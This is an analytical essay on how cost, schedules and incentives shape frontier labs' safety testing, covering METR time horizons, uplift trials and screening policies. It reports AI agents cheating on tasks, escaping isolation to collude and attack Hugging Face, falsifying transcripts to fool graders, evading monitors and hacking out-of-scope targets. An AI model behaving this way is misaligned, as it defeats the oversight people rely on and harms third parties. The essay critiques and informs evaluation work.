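Labs differ in what they buy. VentureBeat contrasts Anthropic's tests with OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, which reports a single prompt-injection score, measured in one setting against attacks OpenAI already knew. OpenAI can presumably afford what Anthropic can, so cost alone explains the difference poorly.

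Agents get less scrutiny for attacks by their own users than for prompt injection. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic ran 61 malicious coding requests ten times each and tried 112 harmful computer-use tasks. The model refused about 92% of the coding attempts and about 85% of the computer-use tasks. These requests were fixed, whereas the automated attacker in the prompt-injection tests had learned from earlier attempts and got 200 tries per scenario. Giving each of the 112 tasks 200 adaptive attempts would cost roughly $39,000 in API fees, which a lab could afford.

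Grading may be part of the reason. In the browser test, a program can check whether a hidden instruction succeeded, but a program usually can't tell whether an agent gave a criminal useful help. Commercial incentives probably matter too, because prompt injection harms a lab's own customers.

Human effort is easier to cut. For chemical and biological risks, Anthropic tested Sonnet 5 only with automated assessments. It skipped expert red teaming and other resource-intensive tests with people because the model was less capable than ones it had already assessed. This is a sensible way to save money on measuring capability, since the stronger models give a rough upper limit. Lower capability is a weaker reason to skip attacks on safeguards, because a less capable model can be easier to jailbreak. A random search like FAR.AI's costs about $5,000 per model, so a lab could run one on every release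 and call in experts for any model it jailbreaks.

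## Testing long tasks and real-world harm when cheap tests run out

Some risks have no cheap test. Labs can't tell from short tasks whether a model could do months of research without help, or from a quiz whether it could help an amateur grow a virus. As models reach top scores on existing tests, labs have turned to staff surveys, long written arguments, trials with people, and investigations after something has gone wrong.

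### Asking 16 members of staff

Anthropic reached this point with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to what a model can do, has a threshold for models that could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic had used automated tests of shorter research tasks to show that a model was below this threshold. Opus 4.6 roughly reached the cut-off scores, so the tests could no longer rule out that it had reached the threshold.

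Anthropic therefore relied mainly on staff impressions of how Opus 4.6 handled long, complex tasks, and on a survey of 16 employees. None of the 16 thought the model could fully automate an entry-level research or engineering job at the company, even with the scaffolds they expected soon. But some thought a powerful enough scaffold might already bring it close to doing so. In one automated test, an experimental scaffold had more than doubled the model's performance.

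Anthropic reasoned that the threshold requires reliable work over long periods, which short tasks don't measure. It said it might build longer tasks but might also have to rely more on expert judgement, as it already does for other risks. This is sensible, since people who use a model every day for real research see things that no test covers. The survey also needed little staff time, one working day in total if each answer took half an hour.

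In its review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options. It noted that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Even 16 clear noes would be weak statistical evidence, since that result wouldn't be surprising if as many as 17% of staff disagreed. A bigger sample would narrow that range, but it wouldn't help if colleagues shared blind spots.

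METR also argued that AI could greatly speed up research before it could replace a researcher. A survey about full replacement would not measure that speedup.

METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own evaluations and the lack of public reports of the model automating a whole field. It said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but the survey provided little evidence for it.

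### From test scores to written arguments

Anthropic had already begun moving away from judgements of this kind. When it released Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that following its policy wouldn't depend on a subjective estimate of ability. These reports assess how a model could do harm through sabotage and what safeguards would prevent it. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of the Opus 4.6 report.

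In August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report covering several kinds of risk. By then its best task-based tests of AI research had saturated. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says the company kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with noticeably less conviction. The report also looked at how fast capabilities were growing. Another commentary, *AI hallucinating misleading information*, says that growth was speeding up but had not reached the policy's threshold of double the rate of progress before AI assistance.

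A lab can measure its own pace of progress without building long tasks. However, this measurement shows acceleration only after it has started, and METR had asked for evidence that would give earlier warning.

It is also hard for outsiders to check. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators had a high level of access and could publish their overall conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, because it could help other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the finding as a possible doubling of AI progress at Anthropic. The policy's threshold is at about that level, so the choice of interpretation could matter a lot.

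Reviewing a lab's written argument costs less than an investigation like that. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relatively lightweight and based it only on the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Reviewers in this position can judge whether an argument is coherent but can't check the lab's facts.

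### Why METR's measurements stop at 16 hours

METR's time horizon, the task length at which a model is expected to succeed half the time, was the best-known alternative to a lab's own judgement. In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

METR calculates the horizon by fitting a logistic curve to a model's results. A simple version is:

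**chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)**

Here *t* is how long the task takes a human expert, *h* is the horizon, and *k* is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%.

The fit works well if the model fails many of the longer tasks. If it passes most of them, the 50% point lies beyond the longest task tested. Suppose the longest tasks take 16 hours and *k* is 1. If a model solves eight out of ten of them, the fit gives a horizon of 64 hours, and if it solves nine, the horizon rises to 144 hours.

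The estimate for Opus 4.6 was already very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the suite has few very long tasks and that METR more often had to guess how long people would take on them.

Errors in these human times also affect the horizon, and the likely corrections would move it in opposite directions. METR (2026) suggests that noise in the times inflates the 50% horizons of the most capable models. Correcting for it might lower them by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. METR also averages only successful human attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. When ErnestScribbler (2026) took failed attempts into account in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, horizons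 rose by 28% to 47%.

The rate of growth is much more reliable. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, the doubling time for horizons changed by less than 10% under every variation. METR's chart is therefore better evidence of how fast abilities are growing than of whether one model has crossed a threshold, which a lab has to decide before release.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to Newsroom America, the new suite includes tasks that would take people far longer and more open-ended ones. In one of these, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers considered none of them useful. This tests judgement, which a program can't grade, so researchers have to spend time scoring every attempt. A test that every model fails also can't show which model came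 closest, which is the opposite problem to saturation.

Even an accurate time horizon may not apply to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR-style horizons at an 80% success rate with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The METR-style estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam extrapolated the METR-style figures from an index of other benchmarks, so part of the gap could come from that extrapolation.

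There are good reasons to expect some gap, though. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, unlike most real work. The people who attempt them also lack an experienced employee's background knowledge, so they take longer, which makes the model's time horizon look longer.

### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced three very different time horizons from the same runs, depending on how METR counted the attempts in which the model cheated. The model cheated often, for example by finding hidden information about the expected answer.

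| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

When a model cheats on a task, the attempt can be counted as a failure, counted as a success, or left out, and METR considered none of these a robust measurement. Counting it as a failure gives too low a figure if the model could have solved the task honestly, and counting it as a success gives too high a figure if it couldn't. Leaving such attempts out removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

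Running the same tasks more times probably wouldn't have helped, because the model would have kept cheating. METR would have had to close the loopholes or change the instructions and run the tasks again, which takes staff time. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often a model cheats, so a time horizon can reflect how carefully someone wrote the task as well as what the model can do.

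METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models and couldn't fully automate AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in capabilities. Like Anthropic in February, METR had to rely on judgement when the test designed for the question didn't produce a usable result.

The evaluation focused on capability, but the model's cheating was also evidence about its propensity to misbehave. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so open, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. METR would worry more if a later model seemed to misbehave much less, since that model might have learned to hide it. Testers would need deep access to a lab's internal systems to tell whether a model was behaving better or hiding its misbehaviour, and they don't get that access in an ordinary evaluation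 before release.

### What a longer task costs

The obvious remedy is to build longer tasks. The table shows what the human baseline would cost, assuming three experts each complete every task at $100 an hour.

| Length of task | Baseline for one task | Baseline for 20 tasks | Time if experts work in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $300 | $6,000 | 1 hour |
| 16 hours | $4,800 | $96,000 | 2 working days |
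| 160 hours | $48,000 | $960,000 | 4 weeks |
| 1,000 hours | $300,000 | $6 million | 25 weeks |

The real cost would be higher because some experts fail or give up. If half of them did, each successful attempt would cost about twice as much. Finding people willing to spend six months on a test problem would also be hard.

METR could afford a $960,000 baseline for 20 month-long tasks, since it announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Time is a harder limit. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and at that pace a lab could release two new models while experts were still working on a 25-week baseline.

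Estimating human time is much cheaper than measuring it. To calculate its expenditure horizon, METR needed to know how much human effort had gone into the model-training contest. According to The Decoder, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and separately asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work per 1% speedup, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

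The contest's improvements added up to a 33-fold speedup, equivalent to about 350 successive gains of 1%. If each gain took 16 hours, repeating that work to measure it would take 5,600 hours and cost $840,000. But METR stresses that its estimate is very uncertain. Most of the contributors' time went into ideas that didn't work, which is easy to overlook when estimating the effort from the successful improvements.

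Longer tasks also cost more to run and check. If one attempt costs $10,000 in compute, METR's usual six attempts cost $60,000 per task for each model. A longer attempt gives the agent more chances to cheat and produces a longer transcript to search for cheating. The task's builders also have to make sure the task can be solved without cheating, and the surest way is to have someone complete it.

### An uplift trial in a real laboratory

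An uplift trial compares what people achieve with and without a model's help. Tests of the model alone can't measure this difference, because someone may get excellent advice and still be unable to carry it out.

Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran one of these trials with 153 novices in a physical laboratory between June and August 2025. They registered their plan in advance and randomly assigned participants to work with language models or with the internet alone on tasks that represented the main stages of building a virus from its genetic material.

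In the group with language models, 5.2% of people completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group without, which was not a significant difference. People with access to a model did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, for example, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without a model, but this difference could also be due to chance.

The completion rates correspond to four of 77 people with a model and five of 76 without one. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a substantial effect. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 9 percentage points lower with a model to 6 points higher, so the models could have nearly doubled the completion rate. A trial would need about 317 people per group, about four times as many as this one had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%.

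If each participant cost an assumed $5,000 in laboratory time, materials, supervision and pay, a laboratory trial of 153 people would cost about $765,000, and one of 634 people would cost about $3.2 million. An AI lab can reduce the cost by asking people to write a laboratory procedure instead of carrying it out. The Opus 4.6 system card includes an uplift trial of this kind on virology protocols. It measures how well a model helps people plan the work, but not whether they could do it.

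The models in Hong and colleagues' trial were out of date by the time the results appeared in February 2026. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025, compared with about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 six months later. Newer models may well have been more helpful in a laboratory too, although software and biology require different skills.

The delay matters less if a trial finds that models help. A clear benefit from mid-2025 models would have been a warning about most of the stronger models that followed. But a finding of no benefit doesn't rule out a benefit from those later models, so a lab would have to pay for another trial.

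### Investigating the attack on Hugging Face

A lab can also learn about serious failures by investigating real incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a hacking test. About 1,200 of them, which were supposed to be isolated, found a way to exchange messages. Around 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for ways to cheat on the test.

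For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They wanted to establish what the agents did, why they did it, whether they tried to hide it and how they worked together. Their evidence came from real events, so they didn't have to consider whether a simulation had been convincing enough, as they would in an automated audit.

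OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and gave the researchers about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. To check how complete the set was, the researchers took 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant message activity.

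The inquiry used about $400,000 in API credits, or about $300 per transcript, which OpenAI provided free. METR took no payment. Three people working ten-hour days for six days would cost $36,000 at $200 an hour, so computing probably cost far more than their time on site. They also needed OpenAI to raise their usage limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million, which an outside group couldn't have arranged with money alone.

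The researchers could not read all 1,300 transcripts themselves because most were very long, often many millions of tokens. If the average were 3 million tokens, or about 2.25 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need 150 hours per transcript. Reading all of them would take 195,000 hours, or about 100 years of full-time work.

They therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts and pick out passages for them to inspect. The model made mistakes, some of which they didn't notice for a while. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive.

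Sol also made up about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. The researchers didn't catch it lying in its analysis, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had. They tried to check its work by hand, but it wrote well over a thousand pages, and the evidence was hard to interpret without a lot of context. METR thinks a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of Sol's errors, but that an investigation of this size couldn't have been done in the time available without AI.

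In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, agents had also falsified parts of the record. The researchers found only small, obvious experiments, but they acknowledge that more sophisticated tampering might be undetectable from a transcript. The agents acted as if an automated grader would read their transcripts and tried to fool it, although OpenAI wasn't using one.

If a transcript leaves something out, neither a better judge model nor more expert readers can recover it, which limits any test that relies on transcripts. A lab may need to spend money on logs that agents can't access. In October, METR argued that companies should treat the tools they use to observe agents as security-critical infrastructure.

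Even after spending $400,000, the researchers couldn't answer some of the most important questions. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had shut off, so the researchers couldn't test it under different conditions the way AISI tested Mythos 5. The agreed scope also excluded whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse, and how training had produced the behaviour. The inquiry described one incident in detail but didn't estimate how often such behaviour occurs.

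ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken into using the intended flaw. The agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually been given one of these impossible tasks. Removing those tasks beforehand would have taken expert time, because it can be hard to tell whether a flaw is exploitable, but it would have removed much of the agents' reason to cheat.

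## Judging whether cost explains what labs report

A lab's system card doesn't list the tests the lab decided not to run, so a reader has to infer them from the tests it did publish. The useful details are the unit of testing (one reply, a simulated conversation, an agent task, a long task or a trial with people), the number of cases, the grader and the compute limit. If cost decides what labs measure, tests that use the expensive units should be missing or have very few cases.

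### The tests behind GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the company's first model to reach "Critical" cyber capability, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. The table lists the main tests, with "Not given" where OpenAI's description of the test omits a detail.

| Property | Unit | Cases | Grader | Compute limit |
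|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handling harmful requests | One reply in a difficult conversation | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Handling self-harm and mental health | Simulated conversation, every reply scored | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Resisting prompt injection | Agent task | 1,810 attacks | Not given | Up to 15 attempts |
| Reporting its work honestly | Coding task, final message scored | Not given | Not given | Reasoning effort only |
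| Staying within its authority | Last turn of a real coding job | 54,218 | Judge model | Not given |
| Knowledge useful for biological weapons | Written question | 60 to 322 per test | Answer key for multiple choice | Not given |
| Exploiting known software flaws | Agent task | 869 | Program and judge model | Token cap |
| Attacking a browser and an operating system | Long agent task, 12 to 41 hours | 2 targets | Experts | Up to 64 subagents |
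| Debugging AI research | Agent task that took researchers hours to days | 41 bugs | Not given | Not given |
| Improving a small AI model | Agent task | 12 | Program, with a judge model to catch cheating | One GPU for five hours |

Seven of the ten rows cover tests of agents, so OpenAI doesn't test only short exchanges. In the browser test, Astra had a working exploit after 29 hours. Experts then found that the browser build it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections, so they had Astra spend another 12 hours adapting the exploit to the official release.

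A narrower version of the cost hypothesis fits the evidence better. The longest rollouts measure capability, while the honesty tests are short. One scores the final message of a coding task, and another checks whether Astra admits that its search tool isn't available. The test with 54,218 cases replays real coding jobs from inside OpenAI, but the earlier conversation is fixed and Astra produces only the last turn. This test can detect a model deleting data without permission, but not a lie that builds up over a week, like those in the simulated consulting project described at the start.

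Cost could explain the difference. One successful attack proves a capability, but it takes about 300 clean rollouts to show that a misbehaviour happens less than once in 100. If each rollout lasted 41 hours and an expert had to supervise it throughout, supervising all 300 would take one person 12,300 hours, or about six years of work.

Anthropic's published tests show a similar split. The Opus 5 audit used simulated sessions, and Sonnet 5's misuse tests used fixed requests. But Anthropic relied mainly on staff impressions to judge whether Opus 4.6 could replace a researcher, which would take months to test directly.

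Both companies publish long system cards, so this comparison can't show how cost affects a lab that publishes little. Such a lab may have run fewer tests or not published the results.

### How counting can mislead

The number of cases in a test is a poor guide to how much the test shows. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research ran Astra 10,000 times on a simulated research task and found that it falsified data labels in 17 runs. Those runs measured one behaviour in one situation. The browser and operating-system tests had only one target each, but these two long attacks showed that Astra could break into widely used software by itself.

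The way a lab scores refusals can matter more than the number of questions. Astra got 63% right on one of OpenAI's biology tests, which has 60 multiple-choice questions. OpenAI also gives an adjusted score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, so that safety training doesn't hide what the model knows. Counting Astra's 16 refusals as correct raises its score to 90%, which moves it from below the 80% expert baseline to above it.

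OpenAI used a "helpful-only" version of Astra, which doesn't refuse, for harder biology tests. Asking that version 60 questions should cost a few dollars at most and would show how many of the 16 answers the model knew, so price can't be the reason for using an upper bound here.

Counting headings is no more reliable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update from October 7, has a section on multi-turn jailbreaks but none on harmful requests to agents. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra and came out 19 days later, has a section on harmful requests to agents but none on multi-turn jailbreaks. OpenAI is more likely to have chosen different tests for different models, or put some results under another heading, than to have dropped one concern and discovered another.

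Labs can also keep reporting a test after it has stopped being useful. OpenAI wrote in September that TroubleshootingBench, a set of 156 questions about laboratory mistakes, might be close to saturation and that it was considering retiring the test. Eight weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) still included it. Rerunning an old test costs very little, so labs can keep using it long after they would have stopped paying for an expensive one.

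A missing test doesn't always leave people less safe. OpenAI reports no new laboratory trial of whether Astra helps novices with biology. It relies on earlier trials, red teaming, outside testers and four written tests, and treats the model as "High" risk as a precaution, though it says further laboratory trials might change this conclusion. A lab that assumes the risk is high can put safeguards in place without waiting for an expensive trial, but its model will then refuse more harmless questions.

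It is more useful to ask which results could change a decision. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) makes this easier by separating the evaluations it uses to assess each danger threshold from "additional informational assessments". A missing evaluation in the first group matters more than any number of extra tests in the second.

Cost may explain why a lab didn't run a test, but it can't explain why a lab that ran one left out the sample size, which costs nothing to report. OpenAI leaves out the number of conversations for several tests in the table, though whoever ran them knows it. Such omissions are widespread, since most of the sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked left out the compute limit. The Belfer Center's count of outside evaluations doesn't show how long each tester had or what the lab let them see.

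### What the rival explanations predict

The four explanations often predict the same gap in what labs report, because expensive tests also tend to be slow and hard to design. Their predictions differ more about what would close that gap.

| Explanation | Where the gaps should be | What should close them |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Expensive tests | Lower prices |
| Release schedules | Slow tests, including cheap ones | More time before release |
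| Incentives | Tests likely to embarrass the lab or expose it to lawsuits | Outside pressure, or an incident that is already public |
| Conceptual difficulty | Properties that nobody knows how to define or score | New ideas, whatever the budget |

The cost of using Astra gives a rough test of the first prediction. *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026) lists its token prices as $10 per million read and $50 per million written, two and a half times those of GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra needs fewer tokens. The security company Irregular estimated that if token prices were equal, each solved cyber task would cost a third as much with Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol. By that estimate, a solved task costs about 17% less at the actual prices.

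Agent testing had therefore become only slightly cheaper, but OpenAI added at least seven new agent tests. Some of them followed directly from the attack on Hugging Face. In one, OpenAI took the hardest problems in ExploitGym, the hacking test involved in that attack, and placed a second target in the surrounding infrastructure, where the agent had no permission to go. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the second target in 55.4% of rollouts, and Astra never did. OpenAI could have afforded this test before July, but it got the idea, and a strong reason to act on it, from the attack on Hugging Face.

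OpenAI has also replaced cheap graders with better ones. It is retiring a DNA-design test in which a computer model scores the designs, because a capable AI could learn to copy that model's mistakes. Three new biology tests instead score predictions against unpublished laboratory results. For a test of finding software flaws, OpenAI decided that the public grading program couldn't identify the cause of a flaw reliably enough, so it had another agent audit each solution. In these cases, OpenAI noticed the weakness and paid for better grading, which counts against the original hypothesis that cheap graders hold labs back.

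A fairer test of the price prediction is under way. Willison reports that GPT-6.2 Astra costs 20% less per token than GPT-6 Astra, but 60% less for text it has already read ($0.40 per million tokens instead of $1). Most of the input in a long rollout is text the model has already read. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the input for a 200-step rollout now costs about $9.60, down from $21.90, while a one-turn test costs only 20% less. If price is holding back long tests of honesty, they should become more common over the next few releases.

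OpenAI published safety results for new models or products seven times in 75 days, counting two appendices to the Astra card. The October 7 and October 26 documents both have sections on harmful requests, images, prompt injection, health advice and factual errors. OpenAI already had automated tests for all of these, which it could repeat in days. A three-month trial with people wouldn't fit this schedule, however much OpenAI spent on it.

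Outside testers face the same pressure. Apollo Research had three days with Astra, and the UK AI Security Institute finished four tests of how easy the model is to monitor but couldn't complete the agentic ones. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence either way, because it had so little time and saw so many signs that Astra recognised the tests.

But labs choose their schedules. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks in August while it secured its research systems, and put its largest planned training run on hold. Labs can make time when they think the reason is good enough, so when a lab skips a test because of a short deadline, somebody has still decided that the test wasn't worth a delay.

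**Incentives.** The Astra card includes several results that don't help to sell the model, which suggests that labs don't simply avoid embarrassing tests. OpenAI says that Astra's written reasoning is less useful for catching misbehaviour than that of earlier models, and that the model can sometimes evade its monitors when told to. It also publishes the AI Security Institute's finding that Astra attacked targets outside the permitted scope in 60 of 499 simulated hacking exercises. When the instructions ruled out using the internet, it did so in two of 500.

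This is weaker evidence than it looks, because outsiders can't see what a lab chose not to publish. The incentive may also affect the details more than the choice of topic. cheema complains that Anthropic measured how often Mythos 5.2 recognises a test but described the results confusingly and disclosed them incompletely. OpenAI did a simple version of the missing analysis for Astra, which had 53% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol in a replay of coding jobs. When OpenAI left out the cases where either model mentioned being in a test, the figure was about 57%, so at least the awareness that Astra put into words doesn't explain its better score. The comparison needed no new rollouts, so cost is a poor excuse for omitting it.

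Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI removed a chart from the section on how models reason about their graders and monitors, and said this was to reduce confusion. It recorded the removal in a public change log and added examples of the behaviour, which companies don't normally do when they want to hide a bad result.

Deciding what score counts as dangerous is a conceptual problem that more money can't solve. OpenAI describes setting a threshold as difficult for each of its three new biology tests. In one, a model predicts how well bat coronaviruses enter cells carrying receptors from 35 mammals. OpenAI chose a threshold of 0.75 after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored 0.42, so the exact threshold hardly matters for that model, but it will matter for one that scores 0.7. Running the test more often won't show whether 0.75 was the right choice.

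OpenAI noticed in internal testing that agents working for the same user sometimes contact each other without being asked, but it says none of its published measurements capture this. Cost is probably not the reason, since running these tests would presumably cost no more than running its other agent tests. Embarrassment is also unlikely, because OpenAI disclosed the gap voluntarily. The company probably hasn't yet worked out which of these contacts are harmful and how to score them.

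Gaps that exist because nobody knows how to test a property can close quickly, though, once someone has a workable idea. By October 7, OpenAI was reporting results for Blocker Deception, a test of whether a model tells the user about obstacles that stopped its work. The test is cheap to run and easy to understand, and it appears again in the GPT-6.2 card. Long-running deception is harder to test, because the tester needs a believable project, a way to tell lies from honest mistakes, and someone to follow the project from start to finish.

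### Whether money can limit a large lab

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to its securities filing. A $10 million inquiry, 25 times the computing cost of METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, would take about 0.06% of that. Although revenue isn't profit, very few of the tests described so far are too expensive for a company of this size.

One reply is that labs repeat tests, since they may test several checkpoints (versions saved during training) as well as each finished model. Suppose a lab with Anthropic's revenue released models as often as OpenAI did this autumn and spent $10 million testing each one. It would spend about $74 million a quarter, or 0.4% of revenue. That would be a large safety budget, but the lab could afford it, and most releases wouldn't need the full programme because they are closely related to an earlier model.

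Chips are scarce even for a lab that can pay for them, because each one used for testing is unavailable for training or for customers. OpenAI reports that one part of its automated red teaming of Astra used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, measured in units of the older A100 chip and counting only the model under attack. That is about 280 chips running for a month, or $400,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. The true total was higher, but a lab that trains frontier models can find a few hundred chips for something it considers important.

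OpenAI used much less computing on PostTrainBench Lite, which gives an agent five hours on one newer H100 chip to improve a small AI model, for each of 12 combinations of model and task. The full version allows ten hours. One Lite run uses 60 GPU-hours, so restoring the full time limit would add another 60, or about $180 at an assumed $3 an hour, plus tokens. OpenAI gives no reason for the cut. Saving money is an unconvincing explanation, because the company used over a thousand times as much computing on jailbreaks. Convenience seems more likely, since researchers who run a test repeatedly would rather wait five hours than ten.

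The strongest reply is that qualified staff are scarce. The experts who supervised Astra's attack on a browser had to recognise that the first exploit worked only because some protections were missing. Few people can do that, and many of them are probably busy fixing the flaws that AI systems find. Hiring takes months, and an expert on viruses can't fill in for an expert on browsers. Staff time is a cost in the broad sense, but even with a bigger budget, a lab could add little of it before the next release.

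So the cost hypothesis depends on what counts as cost. If "cost" includes money, chips, staff and calendar time, the hypothesis explains nearly every gap, so it rules out very little. If it means money alone, the hypothesis explains why universities run small tests but doesn't explain the largest labs' choices well. For those labs, the evidence fits better with a shortage of expert attention, which they direct to whatever seems most urgent. For Astra, that was hacking, the subject of both the longest rollouts and the recent scandal.

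At least one property is too expensive to measure directly. OpenAI says that its test of small-scale training doesn't show whether Astra could design and operate a frontier training run. The direct test would be to give the model such a run, which could cost $50 million to $100 million per attempt by Hugging Face's estimate. No lab would pay for 300 attempts. A lab would instead have to learn from how the model helps with real runs, where people correct its mistakes.

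Labs sometimes accept large, continuing costs for safety. Constantin reports that OpenAI's monitoring system for its riskiest work adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, and that the company says it won't pass that cost on to customers. If the covered work occupied 10,000 chips, monitoring would need another 2,000, about seven times as many as the red-teaming search would occupy over a month. OpenAI has since extended similar monitoring to most outside use of Astra with tools.

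Monitoring means watching real work rather than setting up a test, so it isn't an evaluation. It is still strong evidence that a lab like OpenAI can afford to look for misbehaviour. The timing reflects less well on OpenAI, which announced the 20% figure in August, a month after its agents had broken into another company's systems. The price of monitoring had not dropped sharply in between.

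## Dividing the budget and paying for the tests that get skipped

Even a rich lab has too few experts to run every expensive test on every model. The usual compromise is two-stage testing. The lab runs a cheap automated test (the screen) on every model and pays for a deep test only if the screen finds something worrying. This works if the screen catches most of the models that have a problem. Otherwise, the lab will often skip the deep test on the models that most need it.

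### How OpenAI's framework divides the work

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses two stages for three kinds of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

1. Every model the framework covers goes through "scalable evaluations". These are automated tests with cut-off scores, chosen in advance, that suggest the model may have become dangerous.
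2. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders.
3. If the model stays below the cut-offs, the group may recommend "no further action". If it wants more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as expert red teaming, a laboratory study or an outside evaluation.

The framework's introduction calls for periodic deep dives to check that the scalable evaluations work, but the procedure sets no schedule for them. Outside testing also depends partly on the screen, because OpenAI commits to outside testing of these capabilities only if it thinks a model warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible".

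A danger enters this system, and OpenAI tracks it at every covered release, only if the company can build tests that closely follow the potential for harm. Sandbagging and undermining safeguards are on a separate research list. OpenAI promises to study these threats, develop better ways to measure them, share summaries of findings where feasible and review the research periodically, but it doesn't promise to test for them at every covered release. Some dangers are on the list because they need more research before anyone can measure them rigorously, so the obstacle for them is conceptual difficulty more than cost.

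Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI announced a rewrite of the framework on August 18. The company was still using the existing version on September 1, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyber capability.

The attack on Hugging Face shows what can go wrong when a lab uses an expensive precaution only on models that look dangerous. OpenAI wasn't running its monitoring on the model that broke in. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do.

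### What a weak screen misses

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has some dangerous property. The deep test always finds it, but the lab runs the deep test only after a positive screen. The chance that the property is present and the lab misses it is:

**chance of a miss = 10% × (1 − share of cases the screen catches)**

The chance of a miss is 0.5% with a screen that catches 95% of cases and 6% with one that catches 40%. The table also uses two assumed figures, a false-alarm rate of 10% among harmless models for either screen and a cost of $500,000 per deep test.

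| Policy | Present and missed | Chance of the property after a clean screen | Average deep-test bill per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen catches 95% | 0.5% | 0.6% | $92,500 |
| Screen catches 40% | 6% | 6.9% | $65,000 |
| Deep test for every model | 0% | – | $500,000 |

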